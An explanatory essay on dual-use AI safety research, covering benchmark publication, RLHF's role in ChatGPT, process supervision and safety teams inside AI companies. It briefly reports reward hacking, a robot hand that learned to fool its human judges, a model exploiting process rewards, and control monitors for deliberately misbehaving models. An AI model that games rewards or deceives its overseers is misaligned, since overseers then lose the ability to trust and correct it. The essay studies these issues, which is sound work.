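Critics of publishing capability measurements argue that it could bring dangerous systems closer, because developers can use a good test to see where their models fall short, and an impressive result from an independent group helps them raise money. The objection came up in a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark from Anthropic and its fellowship programme that tests whether models can judge AI safety research proposals. One commenter thought it was almost the same as a benchmark for general research judgement, which Anthropic could train its models to do well on. A member of the team replied that improving on one test of hard-to-check research may not carry over to others, and that models would already be much stronger if it did.

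Defenders of publication usually argue that regulators and the public need information that doesn't come only from the companies selling the models, and that developers would build their own tests anyway. The internal measurements at OpenAI and Google that Naam discusses support the second point, because they make it less likely that METR's tests tell the largest developers much about their own models. Smaller developers may learn more, and no internal test can replace the credibility with investors that an outside evaluator gives a company. So this argument is a better answer to the worry that the tests become training targets than to the worry that they help companies raise money.

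Some evidence may be too useful to competitors to publish. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) presents METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information "could accelerate other AI developers", though it also had an obvious commercial interest in keeping the information secret. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing, but they can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

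Evaluators take other precautions. METR keeps some of its tasks private. When it tests open models through an outside provider, it uses only providers that do not retain the data. It publishes a model's horizon only after the model is public. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld all eight of their tasks and printed the instructions for another task, which they had not used.

Outsiders can't look for mistakes in tasks they can't see. METR compromises by publishing its analysis code and the data behind its estimates, so others can re-analyze the trend. However, ErnestScribbler had to ask METR for more data to test whether better human experts had done the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time.

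Money may be a bigger constraint in future. Testing more capable models requires longer tasks, and people have to be paid to do them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, describes a set of 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, with two people attempting each one, and estimates that the 3,200 hours of work would cost more than a million dollars. At $119 an hour, the rate Jaffe and Sherburn used for their experts' pay, the work would cost about $380,000, not counting failed attempts or the cost of writing the tasks. AI developers can easily afford this and want the results, so evaluators will be tempted to accept their money. Disclosing the funding from the start would have prevented much of the anger over FrontierMath, but a developer that pays for a test may still influence what it measures and see the tasks before its competitors do.

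## Human feedback training and other papers that served both aims

A dual-use paper is one whose results help both safety and capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the most disputed case, because alignment researchers developed it and OpenAI then used it to build ChatGPT. Nearly everyone accepts that it was useful to AI companies. People mostly disagree about how soon someone else would have built it or something about as good.

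### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, such as the score in a video game, but many tasks have no such score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot that cleans a table. A simple formula for a clean table would encourage reward hacking. They linked this problem to worries about AI systems whose objectives conflict with human values. They also gave a capabilities motive, which was that solving the problem would let people use reinforcement learning for many more tasks.

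OpenAI and DeepMind both emphasised safety when they described training from human feedback. In *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI called the method a step towards safe AI and invited readers to join its safety team. DeepMind (2017) presented it as the first result of a collaboration with OpenAI on technical AI safety.

In this method, an agent acts in a simulated world while a person watches pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour and picks the better clip in each pair. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The agent then trains to maximise the predicted reward, and the process repeats with clips of its new behaviour.

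The reward model scores each moment of a clip and adds up the scores. If the totals for two clips are R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is e^R₁/(e^R₁ + e^R₂). Equal totals give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. When the person makes a choice that the model gave a low probability, training adjusts the scores to raise that probability.

This made human supervision practical, because people had to judge less than 1% of an agent's practice, which may take thousands of hours. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which one person made in less than an hour.

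The experiments also exposed a weakness when a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick lines to the scene to help people judge depth. The robot hand was a small working example of a system learning to fool its supervisors, which alignment researchers had worried about in the abstract.

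### The small model that people preferred

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, was trained to predict the next word of a text, so it might respond to a question with more questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which was trained to do what the user asked.

About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which is an efficient way to collect comparisons because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The team trained a reward model on the rankings and used reinforcement learning to raise the scores it gave InstructGPT. The team also penalised InstructGPT for drifting too far from the version that imitated people, because a model that drifts far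 enough can produce bad answers that score well.

Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model, which was the same size as GPT-3, 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included helpful examples. RLHF training for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

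One objection is that the team trained the model to please labellers like the ones who judged it. Ouyang and colleagues tested this with a second group of labellers who had produced none of the training data. This group preferred InstructGPT about as often, so the model had not merely learned the quirks of 40 people. But the second group came from the same contracting firms, so the test is much weaker evidence of how the public would have judged. The team also admitted that its test prompts, which came mainly from users of earlier InstructGPT models, probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, though results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3.

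RLHF made the models better at doing what customers asked, but it didn't give the small model more knowledge than GPT-3. It also made models worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. The team called this decline an "alignment tax" and reversed much of it by mixing in some of the original training.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much extra training computation would have produced the same improvement. For InstructGPT, they estimated a factor of more than 3,900 for following instructions, more than 130 on some other language benchmarks, and no gain on many others. A check that used only the benchmarks with no gain would have missed nearly all of the improvement that made the model easier to sell. Whether InstructGPT had a large capabilities externality therefore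 depends on whether one counts following instructions as a general capability.

InstructGPT also improved on safety. When an answer was supposed to rely only on a text in the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful. But when asked to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3, which fits Critch's warning that an obedient model will also obey people who want to do harm.

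### From WebGPT to ChatGPT

At about the same time, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. The model could search, follow links, scroll and quote passages, taking up to 100 actions per question, which makes it an early example of an agent. Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, and Christiano had suggested the project.

WebGPT's safety aim was to reduce false statements. Labellers struggle to check an arbitrary claim about history or medicine, but they can check whether a quoted passage supports it. People preferred the best model's answers to those of human demonstrators using the same browser 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues warned that this training also rewards a model for picking references that labellers find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. WebGPT mostly improved accuracy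 rather than honesty, so it was mostly an advance in capability.

John Schulman, a co-author of both papers, later led the creation of ChatGPT. In a 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that people who ask a question usually want to ask another, so the obvious next step after WebGPT was a version that could hold a conversation. The team built it on GPT-3.5, which finished training in early 2022. Browsing became less important because the new model had already learned so much. The team later added the data from the instruction-following project. ChatGPT drew directly on two projects with safety aims, but we can't tell from this how much later a similar product would have appeared without them.

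### Ten billion dollars and a few weeks

In early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF. When he began, most researchers he spoke to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took little interest in how it might fail. A working version made it possible to study harder problems, such as supervising a system whose work people can't judge. He accepted that RLHF made AI more useful, but he thought that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and that companies would have adopted RLHF once it became worthwhile. He also argued that avoiding RLHF would have left people underestimating AI for longer and made the change more abrupt when they found out.

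Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed. He thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as about $10 billion of investment.

Christiano at first found this $10 billion figure unreasonable, partly because he had a narrower definition of AI investment in mind. Habryka put total investment for 2023 at $200–500 billion. He guessed that the total could vary by about half from year to year, and that new products caused about half of that variation, or $50–125 billion. ChatGPT would then need to account for 8–20% of that amount, which he thought plausible for the biggest AI product in years. Christiano readily accepted an increase of 2–5% on a total that large. Another commenter doubted the total because four big companies spending $50 billion each would have had to hire about 55,000 people each.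 If the real total was $100 billion, an extra $10 billion would be a 10% increase.

They still disagreed about how much sooner powerful AI would arrive.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason for ChatGPT's success | Free and easy to use, with a better underlying model | RLHF |
| Training on good dialogues without RLHF | About the same effect | Harder to control, so a worse product |
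| Would others have developed RLHF? | Yes, once it mattered commercially | Not clearly, since no other capabilities-focused lab except Anthropic had |
| Effect of the extra money | Like other AI investment | 3–5 times as great, because more of it was aimed at AGI |
| Time by which ChatGPT's release brought powerful AI closer | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

Christiano estimated one to two weeks for the extra investment alone. Multiplying this by Habryka's factor of three to five gives 3–10 weeks. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between Google and Microsoft, which helps explain why his range was even higher than that.

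These figures are for the release of ChatGPT, and RLHF deserves only part of the credit or blame. Habryka gave it at least half, which implies at least 4–8 weeks. If it deserves only a tenth, Christiano's range implies less than three days. So the two disagree much more about RLHF than about ChatGPT, mostly because they disagree about what other people would have built.

Patel asked Schulman whether anyone could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman thought that someone with access to GPT-3.5 could have got fairly close without reinforcement learning, but only by repeatedly having people edit the model's answers and training on the results, which would not have been easy. His answer gives some support to Christiano's view that a substitute existed and to Habryka's view that it would have been hard to make.

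Researchers elsewhere were already working on instruction-following too. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 trained on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks rewritten as instructions. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time, so these alternatives were clearly worse for what customers wanted. In WebGPT, reinforcement learning was easy to replace, but the replacement also relied on human comparisons. Generating 64 answers and using the reward model to choose the best one beat plain imitation 68% of the time, while reinforcement learning beat it 58% of the time.

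Habryka also pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved far worse than ChatGPT when it appeared in early 2023. One commentator guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. The example is weak evidence. Others in the discussion thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself more than some older models without RLHF.

Whether somebody else would have developed RLHF anyway also depends on who counts as somebody else. Habryka set Anthropic's RLHF system aside because Anthropic employed many of the same people. DeepMind had also used RLHF to train a chatbot, Sparrow, which it described in September 2022, before ChatGPT came out. But DeepMind had helped develop the method in 2017, so Sparrow doesn't show that a company without those ties would have done the same. Christiano expected that Schulman would have built something equally good without him. Habryka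 replied that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have held back if someone had made a forceful case against the work. If everyone worried about safety had avoided RLHF, the delay would have been longer than if only Christiano had.

Even then, a comparable product would probably have arrived only months later. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so OpenAI already had a model that would have shown the public how far AI had come. Delaying a chatbot by six months would delay powerful AI by much less, because companies would keep training larger models in the meantime.

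### A rough model of acceleration

RLHF may be an unusual case, so it's useful to ask how much safety research speeds up capabilities in general. A simple model from the same debate multiplies three numbers. A is safety researchers' share of all AI researchers. B is how much a safety researcher who ignores this effect speeds up capabilities, relative to a capabilities researcher. C is how bad a month of acceleration is, relative to how good a month of safety progress is.

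Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI researchers work on safety, and that each speeds up capabilities a tenth as much as a capabilities researcher does. Together, they speed up capabilities as much as ten capabilities researchers would. In a month, they produce a month of safety progress and about 1% of a month of capabilities progress. If a month of capabilities progress does ten times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good, the harm cancels 10% of the benefit. If only 10 of the 1,000 worked on safety, it would cancel 1%.

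The values of A and C were meant to be cautious, and B was a guess. Critics of safety work with externalities often seem to assume a much higher B, so the table varies B and keeps C at 10. Each entry is the harm from acceleration as a share of the benefit to safety.

| Relative effect on capabilities (B) | 1% of researchers work on safety | 10% of researchers work on safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 10% |
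| 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 1,000% |

If B is 0.1, researchers have little reason to avoid useful projects because of their externalities, but if B is 10, externalities would be almost their only concern. C matters just as much, so someone who thinks a lost month is 30 times as bad as a month of safety progress is good would need to triple every entry.

After further adjustments, the model's author estimated the harm at about 1%, partly because computing power, experience with products and other factors also bring powerful AI closer, so research is responsible for only part of the speed. The author also thought that avoiding 30% of safety topics would reduce safety progress by far more than 30%, because everyone would crowd into the remaining topics.

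One weakness is that B is an average and may hide a few extreme cases. Suppose 99 safety projects each have a B of 0.05 and one has a B of 20. The average is about 0.25, which looks reassuring, but the one project causes 80% of the acceleration. RLHF could have been such a project. If so, discouraging all safety work with commercial uses would be a mistake, and so would relying on the average when deciding whether to publish work that might be another extreme case. The model also assumes that the safety work is useful. If it isn't, even a small acceleration is too much.

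### The case for a higher bar

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a 2023 post from the AI safety company Conjecture, rejects much of Christiano's reasoning. It argues that before ChatGPT, few researchers worked at the frontier and they faced little market pressure, so a technique that looks obvious in hindsight might have gone unused for years. The post's example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. A small group around the game AI Dungeon knew about the technique a few years before it became widely known and developers began training models to use it.

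The post also argues that small accelerations add up if every alignment researcher excuses their own, and that money and prestige make it easy to find reasons for capabilities work. It concludes that such work requires overwhelming evidence that it will help alignment, whereas Christiano would compare the expected harms and benefits. The worry about motivated reasoning is sensible, but one commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind and at a Berkeley research centre had mostly felt the opposite pressure, including discomfort at possibly contributing to a catastrophe.

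The most disputed argument is that early progress compounds, so a small push now makes dangerous AI arrive much sooner. A commenter replied that this is wrong if capabilities grow exponentially. Suppose they double every year and a discovery suddenly raises them by 2%. Every later milestone then arrives about ten days sooner, whether it was two years away or twenty, even though the gap in capability keeps growing.

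Compounding matters more if capabilities also raise their own growth rate, as they might when AI systems do AI research. In the simplest model of this kind, growth is proportional to the square of capability, and capability becomes infinite at a finite date. A 2% boost brings that date forward by about 2% of the time remaining, which is nearly five months if the date is 20 years away and about five weeks if it is five years away. The post doesn't show which kind of growth to expect, and an early technique like RLHF would look considerably worse if capabilities do raise their own growth rate.

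### Induction heads and new architectures

Interpretability research has influenced capabilities in a different way. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, which are parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. If a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace and the name Ada appears again, an induction head makes "Lovelace" a likely next word. The researchers argued that induction heads account for much of a model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt. Their broader aim was to understand models well enough to make them safe.

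Other researchers used the finding to look for a kind of model that needs less computation. Most language models are transformers, which compare every word with every earlier word, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation for this step. State-space models avoid this steep increase, but in 2022 they were worse at language. A group centred on Stanford turned the behaviour of induction heads into a small test, in which a model had to recall what had followed a given symbol earlier in a sequence. Existing state-space models did badly on it. The group designed a new component, H3, to store and compare earlier items. It passed the test and came close to a transformer on ordinary text.

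The 2023 paper on Hyena, an architecture from an overlapping group, used a wider set of such tests. Hyena matched transformers on standard text with about 20% less training computation, and its core operation was about 100 times as fast as a well-optimised transformer's on texts of 64,000 tokens. Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the paper shortly before he turned most of his attention to safety.

H3 and Hyena tested small models with a quick method taken from the safety research on induction heads. This probably saved some time, but H3's designers also used a similar memory test that was several years older, so they could have made some of the same progress without that research. Neither architecture replaced the transformer, but H3 influenced Mamba, a later state-space design that some companies now combine with transformer components.

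At the time, one safety researcher thought H3 might be an early sign of interpretability leading to better architectures, while another could not name any state-of-the-art model whose gain in accuracy had come from interpretability. Both could be right, because H3 and Hyena mainly aimed to reduce the computation needed to process long texts, rather than to improve accuracy.

### Checking each step

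Researchers had similarly mixed motives for studying step-by-step supervision. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways to train a reward model that judges solutions to maths problems: outcome supervision, which gives feedback only on whether the final answer is right, and process supervision, which gives feedback on whether each step is right.

The safety argument is that a model rewarded only for its final answers can learn to reach them through bad reasoning. Process supervision rewards reasoning that people have approved, which is also easier for them to follow. If the method carried over from maths to planning, it might help stop an agent from reaching a good-looking result by unacceptable means.

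Labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The reward model learned to estimate the chance that each step was correct, and a solution's score was the product of these chances. A ten-step solution with 98% for every step would score 82%, but if one step were at 30%, it would score 25%. When the reward model chose among many solutions written by a model based on GPT-4, it picked a correct one for 78% of the test problems. On recent exam questions in maths and science, it did so for 73%, compared with 64% for a reward model trained with outcome supervision.

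Later capabilities work focused mainly on the gain in accuracy. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists four methods, including Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM, that label steps automatically. They let a model continue from a given step many times and count how often it reaches the right answer, so a step that succeeds in six of eight attempts might score 75%. This is much cheaper than paying people, but the labels now come from final answers, so the methods lose the main safety benefit, which was that people had approved the reasoning. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) also cites the accuracy result to support a program that checks arithmetic and sources in answers to financial questions.

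It's harder to say how much the paper contributed to reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Lightman and several co-authors worked on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether it used process supervision. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process rewards for R1, another leading reasoning model, and gave up on them. It found that steps were hard to define and to judge, and that the model learned to exploit the reward. R1 learned mostly from final answers that a computer could check.

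Even before that, the evidence for process supervision was mixed. An earlier DeepMind study found that process and outcome supervision led to similar final performance on primary-school maths. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) noted the trend towards process supervision but explored outcome supervision instead. Lightman and colleagues' clearest influence on developers of reasoning models may be their test set. They moved most of the test problems in an existing maths benchmark into their training data and kept 500 for testing. Those 500 became a separate benchmark, MATH-500, which DeepSeek and others used to advertise their models.

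### What safety research took from capabilities research

All of these safety papers depended on earlier capabilities work. Christiano and colleagues trained their agents with standard reinforcement learning algorithms and tested them on Atari games and simulated robots that capabilities researchers already used as benchmarks. One of the algorithms was TRPO, and InstructGPT used its successor, PPO. Schulman helped invent both. Process supervision depended on chain-of-thought reasoning, because a model that gives only an answer has no steps to check.

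Safety researchers also had to wait for better models. In mid-2017 Christiano tried RLHF on the language models of the time, but the results weren't promising enough to continue. His colleagues finished a first version for language in 2019, after more capable models were available. He had hoped to move on quickly to more ambitious methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a person judge. These needed models about 100 times as large as he had expected. Christiano considers this the best argument that early RLHF did little for safety, because researchers could have worked on something else and waited for companies to develop it.

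## Safety and capabilities teams inside one company

Many alignment researchers joined the companies building the most capable models, where they shared colleagues, computers and managers with capabilities researchers. An employer has much more influence over research than a workshop or a benchmark does, because it decides who can use the best models, which results go into products, what researchers may publish and who gets promoted.

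### What the employer controls

The main attraction of doing safety research inside an AI company is access to its newest models and full-scale training. Geoffrey Irving led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In *Reflections on AISI* (Irving, 2026), he identifies research that is easiest to do inside a company, such as work that needs reinforcement learning at full scale or complete access to the internals of the newest models. For example, an outside researcher can test whether a certain reward teaches a small open model to deceive its users, but only the company can repeat the experiment on the model it is about to sell.

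Companies can also deploy safety methods. When AISI began studying control, no developer had defences against a model that misbehaves on purpose, so AISI's researchers simulated such defences and attacked them. Irving reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this kind. But a method is much easier to deploy if it also improves the product. Irving told Time that even companies that want to put safety ahead of economic pressure "are not in a position where that's easy to do".

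Commercial interests also affect what researchers can publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had introduced stricter vetting of papers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on generative AI papers that DeepMind considered "strategic" and says researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers entirely, including comparisons that made its Gemini models look bad. DeepMind says it still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

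Rules like these are meant to protect the company from competitors, but they could also distort the published record on safety. Suppose a company tests ten safeguards and six work. If it publishes all six successes but only two of the four failures, outsiders will see a success rate of 75% instead of 60%. An embargo could also delay the most useful safety methods, since competitors would want any method that makes models noticeably better. Nobody outside DeepMind seems to know how many safety papers the rules have affected.

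A company can influence what its researchers say without blocking any papers. In a comment on *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), an essay about safety research in AI companies, someone who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 recalled that the company guided researchers to respond to questions about extinction by dismissing the idea as science-fiction alarmism and then talking about uses of AI in areas such as health. The safety team needed months of internal lobbying before it could publish more without getting into trouble, and its material still had to be positive in tone. The commenter blamed the middle layers of the company, who didn't know enough to see that powerful AI might come soon, rather than the people at the top. This is one person's memory, but publication records wouldn't reveal this kind of pressure.

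Careers are another source of pressure. Ngo admits that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. An alignment researcher who commented on his essay thought a capabilities job would pay about ten times as much. Researchers also get little credit for holding back from capabilities work, as an alignment group in Prague found after keeping quiet about its ideas for improving language models.

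### Ngo's argument

Ngo worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI. In *What just happened?*, he argues that alignment researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did so much to advance capabilities that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning.

Many researchers chose projects that they hoped would advance alignment faster than capabilities, so they had to guess what would happen if they did nothing. Such guesses are hard to check, and Ngo thinks people could easily find one that supported the work they already wanted to do. A researcher might say that another company would soon build the same system anyway, or that slower progress now would lead to a more dangerous jump later.

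Colleagues could have challenged this reasoning, but Ngo says that they, like him, were afraid to criticise powerful people and too ready to assume good faith. When he reread an old post about the field's reluctance to criticise AI companies, he found that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he did so because he was scared of alienating OpenAI.

Ngo uses "pessimization" to mean a tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals. He concludes that people with this tendency can't be trusted with great power, and neither can communities that fail to hold them accountable. But he doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because he doesn't think he can reliably work out effects on that scale.

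The essay claims that safety researchers sped up capabilities, and that many of them were deceiving themselves or others about why they did the work. Evidence for one claim isn't necessarily evidence for the other. A researcher might sincerely believe that a project will help safety and still speed up capabilities by years.

### OpenAI

According to Ngo, Dario Amodei pushed to scale up OpenAI's language models from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and then GPT-3, and justified this largely by arguing that stronger models would help alignment research. Two published histories that Ngo quotes give this some support. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* reports that Amodei said in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". In Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Irving recalls that his team at OpenAI struggled to make language models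 obey instructions and then decided to make the models stronger.

Safety was probably not the only reason for scaling up language models. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", which introduced GPT-3, mainly made the capabilities argument that a large enough model can learn a new task from a few examples. As Ngo understands it, Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China. Accounts also differ on who supported scaling. Mallaby lists Christiano among those who favoured aggressive scaling, but Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2.

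By 2018 alignment researchers had several proposals for supervising systems more capable than people, including debate. Ngo points out that these researchers mostly went on to do engineering work on RLHF, which a capabilities researcher with foresight would also have chosen. He knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to study such supervision in a more principled way, and says neither got very far. OpenAI's commercial interests could explain this, but so could Christiano's discovery that debate needed much larger models than he had expected.

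Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, remembers John Schulman arguing for viewing WebGPT, a model that could browse the web, as an alignment project. The argument was roughly that a model would be more honest if it could look things up. Another researcher on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team remembers telling the people involved that this was a bad argument. Schulman's own account of how WebGPT led to ChatGPT supports this part of the history, but Ngo's claim that ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code is based on what he heard from colleagues.

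Ngo disputes Christiano's view that ChatGPT could have done about as well without RLHF, citing the finding that labellers preferred a small InstructGPT model to the much larger GPT-3. He mistakenly says that this GPT-3 had been trained to imitate good answers, but Ouyang and colleagues used ordinary GPT-3, which had no such training. Their result shows what imitation and RLHF achieved together, so it can't show that imitation alone would have been much worse. In WebGPT, where researchers compared the two directly, reinforcement learning did only modestly better than imitation.

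### DeepMind

DeepMind was slower to adopt large language models. Its senior researchers, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, believed that an AI system needed some experience of a real or simulated world. Ngo recalls that its few language projects in 2018 and 2019 used game-like environments. Mallaby, whom Ngo quotes, writes that Irving "tipped the balance" when he arrived from OpenAI. Irving knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times as large as GPT-2. He couldn't say so, but he urged his new colleagues to catch up. He also argued that language records what people have learned from the world, so a model could learn much of it from text.

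In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, which had 280 billion parameters. Irving then led development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. *Google’s Rule-Respecting Chatbot* explains that DeepMind used people's judgements to train classifiers to recognise when the chatbot broke rules of conduct. For example, the rules banned threats and pretending to be human. In DeepMind's tests, people who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time.

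Sparrow was therefore a real attempt to control a model's behaviour, but it was also commercially useful. *Google's Rule-Respecting Chatbot* presents the research as a way for Google to deal with offensive or untruthful answers when ChatGPT seemed to threaten its search business. Hassabis had expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy, but he changed his mind, and Ngo quotes him as saying, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." This is good evidence for Ngo's causal claim, because Hassabis ran the whole company and had not advocated the method. Ngo also says that Sparrow was important for Gemini, but he doesn't document how.

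Ngo remembers people at DeepMind arguing that language models were a safer route to AGI than the company's usual reinforcement learning. He doubts they were sincere, since anyone scared of reinforcement learning should have been very reluctant to pioneer RLHF. But someone could consistently fear an agent that learns all its behaviour from rewards and still accept a small amount of reinforcement learning, like InstructGPT's, on top of a model that has learned from human text.

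### Anthropic

Anthropic's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), describes an attempt to train an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. Ngo objects that no such assistant existed yet, so Anthropic was inventing one to have something to align. He finds it absurd that the company said it was tackling alignment directly when it was building the predecessor of its Claude models.

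The paper was more modest than this suggests. It mostly studied simple methods, such as starting the model's input with examples of a helpful assistant, and compared ways of learning from people's preferences. Ngo's description fits the 2022 follow-up better. Anthropic trained an assistant with RLHF and reported that this improved larger models' results on almost all of its standard language tests. It openly presented better capabilities as a benefit of alignment training.

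Ngo thinks the word "harmless" also changed the research agenda. Many of Anthropic's early examples of harm involved offensive or biased remarks, and he describes the resulting field as product safety or, less charitably, brand safety. One commenter wondered whether stopping a model from writing pornography might be useful practice for stopping it from explaining how to make biological weapons. That would be a good defence of the early focus if the same methods work in both cases. Even then, a company has a commercial reason to work first on the outputs that would embarrass it most.

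Ngo gives Anthropic credit for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT. Amodei has said in an interview that Anthropic held back a usable chatbot because it feared speeding up the race, but the commenter who cited the interview wanted confirmation from someone with less of a stake.

### Did the work speed up capabilities?

Based on these histories, alignment researchers almost certainly contributed to important commercial systems, but it is much harder to estimate how much sooner those systems arrived as a result.

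Ngo examines the common defence that somebody else would have done the work. Alignment researchers were heavily involved in all three of the ChatGPT-like systems he describes from 2022. Suppose each of three teams expects the other two to finish a chatbot within months, and so decides that its own work makes little difference. Each may be right about the others. But if all three would have stopped had they reasoned differently, together they brought chatbots forward by however long a fourth team would have needed.

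Another team might soon have built a chatbot like ChatGPT. In 2021, Google announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, which came from a part of the company with no particular focus on alignment. Google had not turned LaMDA into a popular product by the time ChatGPT came out, so it is unclear how long the public would have waited for one without ChatGPT.

Another defence, similar to Critch's point about idle computing power, was that faster progress would use up an "overhang" of unused resources before the overhang could cause a sudden jump. Ngo objects that people applied this argument to whichever part of AI progress they wanted to speed up, and assumed that something else would keep the whole process slow. Some defended better algorithms this way and others defended more investment, until hardly anything was left to slow AI down. He remembers Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,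 arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster algorithmic progress would reduce an overhang of computing power. When Ngo later heard of Altman's plans to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, he felt that Altman had lied about his motives.

One commenter defended a more careful version of the argument. In their example, AI systems become able to automate AI research in 2028, when the world has 10 million suitable chips, instead of in 2032, when it has 40 million. People would have less time to prepare, but the most dangerous stage would probably go more slowly because fewer chips would be available. The commenter admitted that the argument might fail if impressive AI leads people to build chips faster. Such a buildup seems to have happened on a large scale. Ngo cites an estimate that AI investment accounted for 39% of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025.

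### Were the researchers fooling themselves?

The evidence about motives is much weaker. Ngo infers self-deception because the arguments were bad and conveniently supported prestigious work, but people can also make bad arguments honestly. One commenter thought most of the disagreement came from different assumptions about AI, such as how much alignment research AI systems will eventually do. Someone who expects them to do 90% of it has good reason to worry less about speeding up capabilities.

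Two replies about specific people also count against Ngo's explanation. Christiano and Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT, both left OpenAI to join a small organisation doing alignment theory, which is a strange choice for people attracted mainly by money and influence. Ngo answered that a few years at a leading company may bring most of the benefits. That could be true, but it makes his explanation harder to test, because it then fits both those who stay and those who leave.

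The other reply concerned Eliezer Yudkowsky, a sharp critic of mainstream alignment research, who had praised an early OpenAI paper that used RLHF to summarise text. His reason was apparently that its researchers predicted the method would break down if pushed too far, then measured when it did. Ngo called this surprising and said it moved him a little towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet at the time.

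Ngo also withdrew his accusation that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably language models improve as they get larger. He had inferred this from Amodei's role as the paper's senior author. Commenters replied that the paper had stayed unpublished for about six months, and one had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed its release. If a former OpenAI researcher could get this wrong, outsiders should be cautious about inferring anybody's motives from what a company publishes.

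Ngo wants the field to treat hard-to-check claims about what would otherwise happen as rationalisation, unless the person making them has shown a lot of integrity, for example by criticising an employer. A critic replied that this kind of reasoning is difficult but has no good substitute, and that such a strict norm would rule out too many useful projects.

### Marks's defence of working on both

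Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, replied to Ngo's essay that he was probably a central example of the people it was meant to persuade. He disagreed with much of its account of good science.

Marks thinks that anyone studying alignment will keep running into questions about capabilities. For example, a researcher who wants to know why a model hides its mistakes may first have to find out how it learns to recognise them, and the answer could also help someone train a better model. Researchers who avoid these questions will understand their own results less well, and other scientists can't build on work done in secret.

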